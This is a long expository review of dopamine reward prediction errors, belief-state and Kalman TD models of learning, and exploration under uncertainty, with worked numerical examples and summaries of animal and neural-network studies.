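# Dopamine, reward prediction error and uncertainty-guided exploration in Bayesian models of the brain

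## Dopamine, reward learning and three kinds of uncertainty

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a small population of neurons releases throughout the brain. It matters for movement, motivation and learning, and disturbances in it play a part in Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia and addiction. Since the 1990s, the leading explanation of its brief rises and falls has been the reward prediction error, roughly the gap between the reward an animal receives and what it expected. On this account, dopamine rises when things go better than expected and falls when they go worse.

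The simplest version of the account treats an expectation as a single number. Bayesian models, which describe learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence, add a measure of how uncertain that number is. An animal that has visited a bush once may expect the same amount of fruit as one that has visited it a hundred times, but the first has far more to learn from going back. Some theorists propose that dopamine also reflects this uncertainty and influences how readily an animal explores.

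### Where dopamine acts and how researchers measure it

The dopamine neurons that matter most for reward learning lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain: the ventral tegmental area, close to the midline, and the substantia nigra, on either side of it. These neurons are few. Puig, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex*, give totals of 20,000 to 30,000 in mice and 400,000 to 600,000 in young humans. The neurons project most densely to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions and is part of a group of nuclei called the basal ganglia. They also project to the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory. This projection is much denser in primates than in rodents, which is one reason to be careful when applying results from mice to people.

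Dopamine neurons fire slowly and steadily without outside input, and this tonic activity maintains a background level of dopamine. Phasic changes are brief bursts and pauses in this steady firing. No single method measures both kinds of activity well and also shows what they do.

An electrode beside a neuron records each electrical impulse to the millisecond, but it does not measure dopamine release. Labouesse, Cola and Patriarchi (2020), in *GPCR-Based Dopamine Sensors*, stress that release does not rise in simple proportion to firing, because mechanisms at the nerve endings adjust it locally. Microdialysis, which draws fluid through a porous probe, measures the background level directly, but each sample takes about five minutes, so bursts are averaged out. Voltammetry detects dopamine from the current it produces at a carbon fibre under a changing voltage. It tracks events within a second,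 but it relies on subtracting the background and cannot distinguish dopamine from the related chemical noradrenaline. This is a serious limitation in the prefrontal cortex, which receives both chemicals and where the background dopamine level in awake rats is roughly a twentieth of that in the striatum.

Fluorescent sensors avoid several of these problems. Researchers build a fluorescent protein into a dopamine receptor and have cells in the target region produce the hybrid, which changes brightness when dopamine binds. Brightness also depends on how much sensor the cells have made, so it is better for measuring quick changes than for comparing dopamine levels across weeks or animals. *Fast and slow* showed that fluorescence lifetime, the tiny delay before an excited sensor molecule emits light, remains consistent when brightness does not. In 2025, *Absolute measurement of fast and slow neuronal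 signals with fluorescence lifetime photometry* introduced a system that uses fluorescence lifetime to measure phasic and tonic dopamine together in freely moving mice. Both differed between regions of the striatum.

All of this evidence is observational. To test causes, researchers use optogenetics, which involves putting light-sensitive proteins into dopamine neurons and switching the cells on or off with light at a chosen moment. The artificial burst or silence may not resemble a natural one. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, raise this concern about an otherwise well-designed study that silenced dopamine neurons without recording what happened to dopamine. In people, researchers usually use drugs that raise dopamine or block its receptors. These drugs reach the whole brain and often act for hours, so they cannot target a single region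 or burst.

### Value, policy and the prediction error

The idea that errors drive learning predates recordings from dopamine neurons. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light and gives the same food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. This effect, called blocking, occurs because the light already predicts the food, leaving no error to learn from. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea from such experiments through mathematical models of conditioning to temporal-difference (TD) learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s.

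TD learning estimates value, the total future reward an agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r is the reward at each moment, E denotes an average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a guaranteed reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81 now. Value also depends on the agent's policy, the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose actions. The same junction in a maze is worth much more to a rat that turns towards the food than to one that turns away.

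An animal that wanted to check V(t) directly would have to wait for all the later rewards and remember what it had predicted. TD learning gets round this with a consistency condition. The value now should equal the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment, and any mismatch is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The agent then adds αδ to V(now), where α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error it corrects. Neuroscientists normally mean δ when they speak of a dopamine reward prediction error. Because δ includes the change in expected future reward, good news about future reward produces a positive error before any reward arrives.

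Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and is followed by a reward of 1. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let the value of waiting for the light stay at 0, since nothing indicates when it will come.

| Trial | V(light) beforehand | Error at the light | Error when the reward is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
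| After long training, reward omitted | 1 | 1 | −1 |

On the first trial the reward is a complete surprise, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 when it arrives. After training, the surprise is the light, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when the light comes on and δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the predicted reward arrives. If the reward is omitted, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at the time it was expected.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched this pattern to recordings from monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, the light triggered the burst and the juice no longer did. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below baseline when the juice was due, more than a second after the light,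 though no cue marked that time. The neurons responded similarly to apple and juice, and puffs of air to the hand did not produce the same bursts.

To reproduce the timing, Schultz and his co-authors gave their model a separate adjustable weight for every time step after a cue. They trained it with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. The prediction error moved from the reward to the earlier cue, as in the monkeys, but the model learned the reward's timing well before this shift was complete. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might track time this way.

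Dopamine firing does not match the prediction error exactly. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, point out that dopamine neurons have a very low baseline rate, so their firing cannot fall as far for an error of −1 as it rises for an error of +1. The classic model also has trouble with the timing of reward. Juice that came half a second early or late brought the burst back, but firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. Schultz and colleagues thought their model could handle changes in timing, but Starkweather and Uchida list the missing dip after early reward among the findings it could not explain. They say belief-state learning can explain the missing dip, because the animal infers that the trial is already over.

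Researchers have since disputed the prediction-error account more broadly. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a 2019 experiment on mice in a virtual maze, where many dopamine neurons responded to visual cues or movement in ways the account did not predict. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a rival model in which dopamine marks an event as worth tracing back to its cause, and they found that it outperformed the prediction-error model in all 11 of their tests. Joe Paton's group ran the same tests and found that prediction-error models could explain most of the data. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the original account is "probably too simple" but keep its core. The prediction error is still the best-supported starting point for explaining phasic dopamine, though it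 does not cover everything dopamine neurons do.

### Bayesian updating and the limits of evidence

In the worked example the value of the light rose from 0.5 to 0.75, with no record of how well founded either figure was. Bayesian updating keeps that record. Suppose a lever is either rich, paying on 80% of presses, or poor, paying on 20%, and that the two types are equally common. An animal presses once and the lever pays. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that such a lever would have paid, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

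P(rich | paid) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second reward raises the probability to 0.94, whereas no reward would have returned it to 0.5. The first reward shifted the belief by 0.30 and the second by only 0.14, because the animal had less left to learn. Gershman (2017) argues in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* that such beliefs about how cues relate to outcomes shape dopamine prediction errors. Kalman TD applies similar reasoning to value estimates, tracking a variance as well as a mean.

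Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For probabilities p it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which gives 1 bit for an even chance between two possibilities and 0 for certainty. The animal's uncertainty about the lever falls from 1 bit to 0.72 after one reward and to 0.32 after two. Enough presses would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

The outcome of the next press remains uncertain even when the animal knows the lever is rich. One press in five still goes unrewarded on average, so the entropy of the outcome stays at 0.72 bits. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if evidence can remove it and aleatoric if it cannot. The distinction matters for dopamine because aleatoric uncertainty keeps producing prediction errors after learning is complete. If the learned value of a press is 0.8, each reward gives an error of +0.2 and each failure an error of −0.8, and these errors average to zero.

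### Exploring and exploiting

Now suppose an animal can choose between an untried lever, equally likely to be rich or poor, and a familiar one that gives a reward on 60% of presses. The untried lever has an expected reward of 0.5, so an animal that exploits what it knows will press the familiar one. But trying the new lever once can increase the total expected reward. If the trial press succeeds, the new lever's expected reward rises to 0.68 and the animal should stay with it; if it fails, the animal can go back to the familiar lever's 0.6. Both outcomes are equally likely, so later presses average 0.64 instead of 0.6. The trial gives up 0.1 in expected reward but gains 0.04 on every later press, so it is worthwhile if at least three more presses remain.

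Exact calculations of this kind soon become unmanageable, and models of behaviour usually fall back on simpler rules. The commonest is softmax, which turns the estimated value Q of each action a into a probability of choosing it:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and β sets how strongly differences in value affect choice. With β = 30, an animal would press the familiar lever, valued at 0.6 against 0.5 for the other, 95% of the time. With β = 1, it would press it only 52% of the time, and the entropy of its choices would rise from 0.28 bits to almost 1 bit.

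Softmax thus produces random exploration, but its choice probabilities don't depend on how much the animal knows about each option. If two levers have the same estimated value, softmax splits choices evenly between them, even if the animal has pressed one a thousand times and the other never. Directed exploration needs something more, such as an uncertainty bonus for the untried lever. Researchers also infer β from behaviour, which makes it hard to distinguish exploration from inattention or clumsiness.

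### Uncertain about what?

In *Believing in dopamine*, Gershman and Uchida (2019) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: about the state of the environment, about the value function and about the best policy. They argue that each plays a distinct role in the circuit linking the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, and that all three affect dopamine.

An animal waiting for a reward that sometimes fails to come is uncertain about the state, because the reward may be late or may not be coming on this trial. Waiting longer helps reduce this uncertainty, but it returns on the next trial. Uncertainty about value concerns how much reward a lever gives in the long run. It shrinks as evidence builds up, unless the lever starts giving more or less reward.

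Uncertainty about policy, meaning which action is best, can be low when uncertainty about value is high, and vice versa. An animal may not know whether a lever gives a reward on 70% or 90% of presses and still be sure that it is better than one that gives a reward on 30%. After hundreds of presses, it may know the reward rates of two levers very well and still be unable to tell which is better, because the rates are almost the same. Active inference, a theory that treats choosing as a form of Bayesian inference, links dopamine to confidence about policies. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, describe this as confidence that a chosen policy will lead to the outcomes the agent wants.

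### One chemical, several jobs

Dopamine could signal prediction errors, reflect uncertainty and steer exploration if it did these jobs on different time scales. Gilbertson and Steele, working with a computational model of the basal ganglia, propose that tonic dopamine, together with input from the cortex, switches the brain between exploring and exploiting, which would leave phasic dopamine free to signal errors. Dopamine could also do different jobs in different parts of the brain. In mice, dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum respond to threats and not to rewards, according to work that The Transmitter describes. A single burst of dopamine could also do more than one job. The model in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* uses the brief response of dopamine neurons to new things to help represent uncertainty about value.

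Each role requires different evidence. If dopamine signals reward prediction error, its response should shrink as a reward becomes expected and fall below baseline when the expected reward doesn't come. A burst at a reward isn't enough evidence, because a signal of reward itself would look the same. Adding dopamine artificially should also cause learning where none would otherwise occur. Starkweather and Uchida describe a test of this last prediction by Steinberg and colleagues, who used light to activate dopamine neurons in rodents while the animals received a fully predicted reward. The animals learned about a cue when blocking should have prevented it.

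To test whether dopamine signals uncertainty, an experimenter has to vary how unsure the animal is while keeping the expected reward the same, and distinguish uncertainty that evidence can remove from uncertainty due to chance. Persistent prediction errors make this hard. Niv and colleagues showed that because dopamine bursts can be larger than dips, averaging many errors can leave a residue that resembles an uncertainty signal. Even a clean result could mean either that dopamine carries the uncertainty itself or that it carries an error that other parts of the brain computed using uncertainty.

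Dopamine's role in exploration is the easiest to misread, because anything that changes learning also changes later choices. A drug that made an animal learn faster from each reward could change its estimated values, and therefore its choices, without changing its willingness to explore. Evidence for an effect on exploration would be a change in β, or in the preference for less familiar options, while the estimated values stayed the same.

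## Theory: prediction errors computed from beliefs about hidden states

Uncertainty about the state is the easiest of the three kinds to add to the prediction-error account, because the TD rule can stay the same and only its input, the description of the situation, changes.

### One cue, two situations

TD learning assigns a value to each state. It assumes that the agent knows which state it is in and that the state is Markovian, meaning that it contains everything about the past that helps predict the future. What an animal sees and smells is often not Markovian. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog whose owner picks up the leash. This usually means a walk, but a walk is much less likely if the owner keeps the car keys under the leash and has just said that they are missing, even though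 the leash looks the same.

Suppose an odour always precedes a drop of juice whose size depends on a hidden state. The drop is 1 unit in the poor state and 10 in the rich one, and every five trials the experimenter picks the state again at random. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) gave mice a task of this form in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*. An ordinary TD learner keeps a single value for the odour. Over many blocks that value stays near the average, 5.5, which is wrong in both states. With a learning rate of 0.1, five poor trials lower it only to about 3.7, and then the state may change. A higher learning rate brings the value closer to 1 in time, but it overwrites the value learned in the rich state, which the learner must then relearn.

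The wait after a cue can also be ambiguous. The classic model represents only the time since the cue, as a series of time steps. But if one trial in ten has no reward, an animal that has waited two seconds could be in a trial where juice is still coming or in one without any.

Daw, Courville and Touretzky (2002), in *Timing and Partial Observability in the Dopamine System*, dropped the row of time steps and described the animal's task as a partially observable semi-Markov process. "Partially observable" means that the agent's observations depend on the hidden state but don't fully reveal it. "Semi-Markov" means that each state lasts for a variable time, so a trial can consist of just two states, waiting for the cue and waiting for the reward. They developed the theory further in *Representation and timing in theories of the dopamine system* (2006) and suggested that some puzzling dopamine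 responses come from noise in the animal's sense of time.

In this theory, the agent has a model of the task that specifies how likely each state is to follow each other state, how long each state tends to last, and what the agent is likely to observe in it, including nothing at all. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* applied such a model to rats and assumed that long training had taught the animals these probabilities.

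A more modest repair is to replace the classic model's implausibly exact timing with approximate timing. *Time representation in reinforcement learning models of the basal ganglia* describes models in which each stimulus leaves a fading trace, and different features respond most strongly at different stages of the fading. But these features still depend only on the stimuli and don't include an estimate of which hidden state the agent is in.

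### From belief to prediction error

An agent with a model of the task can calculate a prediction error in three steps. It starts by updating its belief state. If b(i) is the probability it assigns to hidden state i, and o is the latest observation, then

b_new(i) ∝ P(o | i) × Σ_j P(i | j) b_old(j)

The sum adjusts the old belief for the chance that the state has changed from j to i. The agent then multiplies by P(o | i), the probability of the observation if i is the true state, and rescales the results, as ∝ indicates. This is the rule from the lever example, except that the hidden state can now change.

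Next comes value, as a weighted sum over beliefs:

V = Σ_i w(i) b(i)

Here w(i) is the value that state i would have if the agent were certain of being in it. When juice follows an odour regardless of what the animal does, this formula is exact if the weights are correct. When actions affect the outcome, value also depends on the policy, and a plain weighted sum may not be enough.

Finally, the agent computes the usual TD error, δ, taking both values from the weighted sum. It learns by changing each weight by αδb(i), so a state it considers unlikely receives little of the correction. This avoids the ordinary learner's problem with the juice, because during a run of poor trials the agent is nearly sure that the state is poor, so the value it has learned for the rich state barely changes.

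The same steps apply when an expected reward has not yet arrived. *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time* (Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) describes one task in which a reward followed an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, usually near the middle of that range, but only on 90% of trials. A mouse that knows this should start with a belief of 0.9 that the reward is coming. After two seconds without a reward, by which time nearly 60% of rewards would have arrived, the belief falls to about 0.79. After 2.6 seconds it is only 0.30. If the reward is worth 1, and we ignore discounting and later trials, the error when it arrives is 1 minus the belief, so the error grows from 0.1 for the earliest rewards to 0.7 for the latest.

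When every trial ends in a reward, an animal that is still waiting can infer only that the reward must be close. Because future rewards are discounted, its expectation rises during the wait, so later rewards produce smaller prediction errors. Dopamine responses in the mice showed these opposite trends.

### A larger reward with a smaller error

Beliefs can reverse the usual relation between reward and error. For example, suppose an odour has two hidden states, worth 1 and 10, and the agent considers them equally likely at the start of a block. It expects a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. The experimenter then gives a reward of 4, which matches neither state.

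How far a reward of 4 shifts the agent's belief depends on how precisely the agent judges amounts. Suppose it allows for errors that follow a bell curve around each state's usual reward, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A reward of 4 is then nine times as likely in the poor state as in the rich one, so the belief in the rich state drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The next expectation is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and a second reward of 4 gives an error of 4 − 1.9 = +2.1. A first reward of 7 instead raises the belief in the rich state to 0.9 and the expectation to 9.1, so a second 7 gives an error of 7 − 9.1 = −2.1.

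| Reward, given twice | First error | Belief in rich state afterwards | Next expectation | Second error | Second error in ordinary TD (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | 0.001 | 1.01 | −0.01 | −2.25 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | +2.1 | −0.75 |
| 7 | +1.5 | 0.9 | 9.1 | −2.1 | +0.75 |
| 10 | +4.5 | 0.999 | 9.99 | +0.01 | +2.25 |

On the first trial, the larger reward produces the larger error, as in ordinary TD learning. On the second trial, the error is negative for a reward of 7 and positive for a reward of 4. Plotted against reward size, the second-trial error rises to a peak near 4, falls through zero at 5.5, reaches its lowest point near 7 and then rises again. Babayan and colleagues looked for this curve in mice, because an ordinary TD learner starting from the same expectation would produce a straight line.

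The reversal depends on fairly precise inference. If the agent believes with probability b that it is in the rich state after the first 4, the second error is 3 − 9b, which is positive only when b is below one third. An agent that judged amounts with a standard deviation above about 4.4 would still hold beliefs about the hidden state but would show the ordinary ordering. So failing to find the reversal would not by itself prove that an animal has no such beliefs.

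The example also holds the weights fixed, but with α = 0.1, the error of +2.1 would raise the value of the poor state by 0.19 and that of the rich state by 0.02. An agent that kept getting 4s would gradually learn to expect them. The intermediate amounts therefore have to be rare, and in the mouse experiment about 90% of trials were in blocks with the usual 1 or 10.

On this theory, dopamine does not encode uncertainty itself, because uncertainty about the state alters the prediction error only by altering the expected reward. Beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally uncertain, with an entropy of 0.47 bits each, but they lead to errors of opposite sign. An agent that was certain of getting 1.9 would have the same error of +2.1 on receiving 4 as the agent that was unsure, so one cannot infer uncertainty from the error alone. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during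 instrumental learning* aptly states that dopamine "implicitly reflects" beliefs.

### Which parts of the brain might do this

Gershman and Uchida propose that a circuit from the prefrontal cortex to the basal ganglia carries out the steps. The prefrontal cortex computes the belief state from what the animal senses and passes it to the striatum. Neurons there represent features of the belief state, and value is the sum of those features weighted by the strengths of connections. Dopamine neurons compute the TD error from this value, and the dopamine they release strengthens or weakens the connections.

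In the juice example the features can be the probabilities of the two states, but other tasks need more elaborate features. Suppose an animal can make a small sacrifice to find out which state it is in. Checking is most useful when the two states are equally likely, but a weighted sum of their probabilities cannot peak at that point. A striatal neuron that fires most when the states are equally likely would supply the missing feature. Uncertainty about value concerns the weights in this circuit, while uncertainty about policy concerns which action to choose.

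The scheme is attractive because dopamine neurons don't need any information about the task's structure. They perform the same subtraction however certain the cortical input is. Interfering with the cortex should therefore change dopamine errors in a particular way, and Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) tested this in mice in *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex Shapes Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors under State Uncertainty*. When they silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, errors in the task with 90% rewards came to resemble those in the task with 100%, as if the mice no longer considered that the reward might not come. The mice could still estimate timing, which Hennig and colleagues take as a sign that different circuits may handle different kinds of state uncertainty. The hippocampus also contributes to the expectations behind dopamine firing, so the relevant beliefs probably don't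 depend on the prefrontal cortex alone.

### Where beliefs come from

None of this explains how a brain would arrive at a belief state, which Starkweather and Uchida still considered an open question in 2021. One difficulty is that Bayes' rule requires the probabilities that govern the task, and animals sometimes fail to learn them correctly. Another is the number of states involved. The odour task with occasional omissions needs 25 states when modellers divide it into 200-millisecond steps, and the version with two reward sizes needs 44. A full belief state also covers every distinction in the environment, including those irrelevant to reward.

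Dudhabhate and Costa propose that dopamine helps build the animal's internal model as well as use it. In their framework, dopamine prediction errors carry information that defines the model's states, alongside information about value. Hennig and colleagues explored a simpler possibility, that beliefs could emerge from ordinary value errors.

They used recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back on one another so that present activity depends on past inputs. The belief update has the same general form, since each new belief is a function of the old belief and the latest observation. The networks received only the odour and the reward at each time step and had to estimate value. Training adjusted all their connections to reduce the squared TD error, without any information about hidden states or their probabilities. They trained 12 networks, each with 50 units, for each version of Starkweather's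 task.

After training, the networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a model that calculated beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their activity had also become more belief-like. A weighted combination of the units accounted for 61% of the variance in the correct beliefs when every trial had a reward, up from 38% before training, and for 67% when some trials had none, up from 41%. Training did not require this change, because value is a single number and the belief state consists of 25 numbers.

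In networks trained on the task with omissions, activity after an odour returned to its resting pattern soon after the last time a reward could arrive, much as a belief that the reward is coming should fade. All the networks trained without omissions took longer to return.

The smallest networks, with only two units, estimated value accurately and reproduced the expected prediction errors, but their activity encoded beliefs much less well. Dopamine recordings that match the Bayesian model therefore show that an animal's value estimates draw on the relevant parts of its history, but they can't show that the animal holds a full belief state somewhere in its brain.

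Decoding beliefs from neurons would not answer the question either. Hennig and colleagues also built networks with fixed random internal connections, training only the weights that turned activity into value. With suitable starting conditions, these networks did nearly as well, and beliefs could still be decoded from them. But their activity took around 200 time steps to settle after either an odour or a reward, whereas a correct belief takes 15 after an odour. This suggests a test for recordings from the prefrontal cortex. If the cortex has learned the task as the trained networks did, its response to an odour should last longer when rewards are certain than when they are sometimes omitted, whereas a random network's response would last about equally long in both cases.

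Random connections may suffice only because predicting value does not require much precision. In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, a network had to decide at each moment whether to act or wait, and it performed near-optimally only when its recurrent connections were trained. A full belief state might also be worth computing for an animal whose needs change. A network trained to predict water need not represent information that matters only for finding food, whereas beliefs about the environment can be used for both.

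### From slow learning to fast inference

Hennig's networks learned in advance, so they cannot show how an animal moves from learning a task to making inferences about it. In *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) let their networks' connections keep changing throughout. In meta-reinforcement learning, a slow learning process that changes a network's connections produces a faster one that works through the network's activity alone.

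Each network had 20 units and saw two cues, only one of which was followed by reward. The cues kept their roles in the stable task and swapped them every 50 trials in the dynamic task. The networks adjusted slowly to the first swaps, then abruptly became fast. To find out why, Lee and colleagues set the learning rate to zero. Networks facing the stable task could no longer learn the cues' values, but networks experienced in the dynamic task still updated them after every swap. Between trials, the experienced networks' activity now indicated which cue was currently rewarded. This is close to a belief about a hidden state, and the networks had learned it using only TD errors.

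It also allowed the networks to revise a cue's value without direct experience. After a swap, Lee and colleagues presented only one cue for up to 20 trials and then brought back the other. Experienced networks had already changed their estimate for the absent cue, while inexperienced networks had not. Mice behaved the same way. They could also learn other rules. When two odours had always gained or lost their reward together, the loss of reward for one lowered the mice's expectations for the other.

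Mice that adjusted faster also forgot sooner. Licking in anticipation of a newly rewarded odour adjusted with a time constant of 80.5 trials in the stable task and 2.4 in the dynamic one. But mice trained on the stable task remembered which odour was rewarded after a break of eight days, while those trained on the dynamic task had forgotten after one day. This may be because, as in the networks, information held in activity drifts during a long pause, while information held in connections does not.

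Lee and colleagues then looked for the same division in the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps to link cues with outcomes. A drug that blocks changes in connections there impaired mice on their first day of the stable task but had no effect on experts in the dynamic task. Silencing the region's neurons disrupted both groups, so the experts still relied on the region. Because the two groups given the drug differed in experience as well as task, it is hard to say how much of the difference in its effect comes from the swaps and how much from practice.

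The amygdala may not be special in this respect. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* found that mice needed changes in connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, to improve across sessions, but not to learn from trial to trial once they were experts. The networks became fast learners only when their training rule used a long enough stretch of past experience, about 100 trials in most of the simulations. With shorter stretches, they tended to keep relying on changes in connections. It is unknown whether any brain region can assign credit over that many trials.

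### Prediction errors in language models

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) applies the theory's terms to artificial intelligence, describing "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in systems that generate text. Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a problem correctly, and found that fewer than 1% of the units carried enough information for the prediction. A second probe identified units that tracked TD errors, here meaning jumps in the estimated chance of success from one paragraph to the next. Switching off the top 1% of value units, one layer at a time, cut a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, while switching off random units barely changed it. Xu and colleagues present the names as an analogy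 and the causal evidence as preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with those whose activity is unusually large. The results are not evidence about brains. The second probe found units resembling dopamine neurons because Xu and colleagues trained it to look for TD errors, and the experiments do not show that the model uses those units to learn, which is the role the prediction-error account gives to dopamine.

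## Theory: Gershman's Bayesian account of value learning

In the belief-state theory, an agent may be unsure whether it is in the rich state, but it keeps only a single number for the rich state's value. Kalman TD, the model in Gershman's 2017 paper, replaces each of these numbers, or weights, with a probability distribution. The agent's uncertainty about each weight then determines how fast it learns, which cues it learns about and how large its dopamine response should be. Gershman used the model to explain three sets of results that don't fit ordinary TD learning.

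### Learning about an absent cue

The model builds on the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Sutton proposed in 1992 that conditioning works in a similar way. *Explaining Away in Weight Space* (Dayan and Kakade, 2001) extended the idea to backward blocking, in which a light and a sound together precede a reward, and then the light alone precedes the same reward. The second stage weakens the association between the sound and the reward, even though the sound is absent.

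For example, suppose the weights of the light and the sound both start at 0 with a variance of 1, rewards have a noise variance of 1, and the weights don't drift. One joint trial with a reward of 1 raises both weights to 0.33. The agent learns about the sum of the weights but not which cue deserves the credit, so if one weight is higher than estimated, the other is probably lower. Their covariance is now −0.33. When a reward of 1 then follows the light alone, the light's weight rises to 0.60 and the sound's falls to 0.20. In Dayan and Kakade's longer simulation, both weights approached 0.5 over 20 joint trials. Over the next 20 trials, the light's weight rose towards 1 and the sound's fell towards 0.

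This filter treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot represent the order of cues or the delay before a reward. Geist and Pietquin combined the filter with TD learning in 2010. In *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (2015), Gershman applied the combination to a wide range of conditioning experiments. The 2017 paper extended this work to dopamine.

### How Kalman TD updates a value

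Kalman TD starts from three assumptions about how rewards arise. Here N(m, v) means a bell curve with mean m and variance v, w is the list of weights, and x is the list of features present at each moment:

w(0) ~ N(0, σ_w² I)

w(t) ~ N(w(t−1), Q)

r(t) ~ N(w(t)ᵀh(t), σ_r²), where h(t) = x(t) − γx(t+1)

In the first line, the weights start out independent and probably close to zero. In the second, each weight drifts at random from one moment to the next, and the diagonal of the matrix Q gives the variance of each weight's drift. The third rearranges the TD consistency condition so that the reward equals the current value minus the discounted value of the next moment, and adds noise with variance σ_r².

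Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule has an exact solution. The agent's belief about the weights is always a bell curve with mean ŵ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the posterior variances, and the other entries show how the uncertainty about one weight relates to the uncertainty about another. At each moment the agent calculates

α = (Σ + Q)h

λ = hᵀα + σ_r²

δ̄ = δ/λ

and then updates its belief:

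ŵ_new = ŵ + αδ̄

Σ_new = Σ + Q − ααᵀ/λ

The error δ is the usual TD error. The variance of the reward the agent expects, λ, combines epistemic uncertainty about the weights with aleatoric noise. Gershman calls α a vector of learning rates because it has one entry for each weight, including those of absent cues. The agent corrects a fraction α/λ of the raw error δ.

The example below covers the first three trials, each with a reward of 1, for a single cue with a prior variance of 1, a drift variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1. The cue lasts one time step and no other cue follows it, so h = 1.

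| Trial | Variance of the weight, with drift | λ | Effective learning rate | Error δ | Scaled error δ̄ | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.51 | 1.51 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.35 | 1.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The learning rate falls until it settles near 0.10, where drift adds as much uncertainty between trials as each new observation removes.

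Gershman proposes that dopamine neurons encode δ̄, so they respond less when the coming reward is uncertain. How much the agent learns also depends on α, so it can't be inferred from the dopamine response alone. Researchers can use recordings to test whether dopamine scales with the learning rate. An agent that tracks its posterior variances could also use them to decide what to explore.

### Value without a reward

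The first puzzle is sensory preconditioning, in which an animal responds to a cue that never came with a reward. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) played 14 rats two pairs of ten-second sounds, A then B and C then D, with no reward. Over the following days, B came with flavoured milk and D with nothing. At the final test, the rats heard A and C alone and spent more time at the food cup during A than during C.

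In this test, the 52 neurons that Sadacca and colleagues classified as dopamine neurons also responded more strongly to A than to C. (Gershman's text compares A with B, which appears to be a misprint.) They also responded to C, perhaps because the rats had not heard it for days. But the rats had gone equally long without hearing A, and neither sound had ever been paired with milk, so novelty cannot explain the stronger response to A.

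Ordinary TD learning predicts no difference between A and C. It changes a cue's weight only when the cue is present, and no reward was given or expected while A was present. The error was therefore zero, so A's value stayed at zero, like C's.

Kalman TD can change A's value later, through its covariance with B. When B follows A with no reward in between, the agent learns that the two cues have about the same value, whatever that value is. With the settings in the table, γ = 0.98 and one time step per cue, a single pairing leaves a covariance of about +0.20. If a reward of 1 then follows B, B's weight rises by 0.30 and A's by 0.14, although A is absent. A therefore produces a positive prediction error when it appears at the test.

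The main rival explanation is model-based inference. The rats may have worked out at the test that A leads to B and B leads to milk, without having stored a value for A. Two later experiments favour this explanation over Kalman TD.

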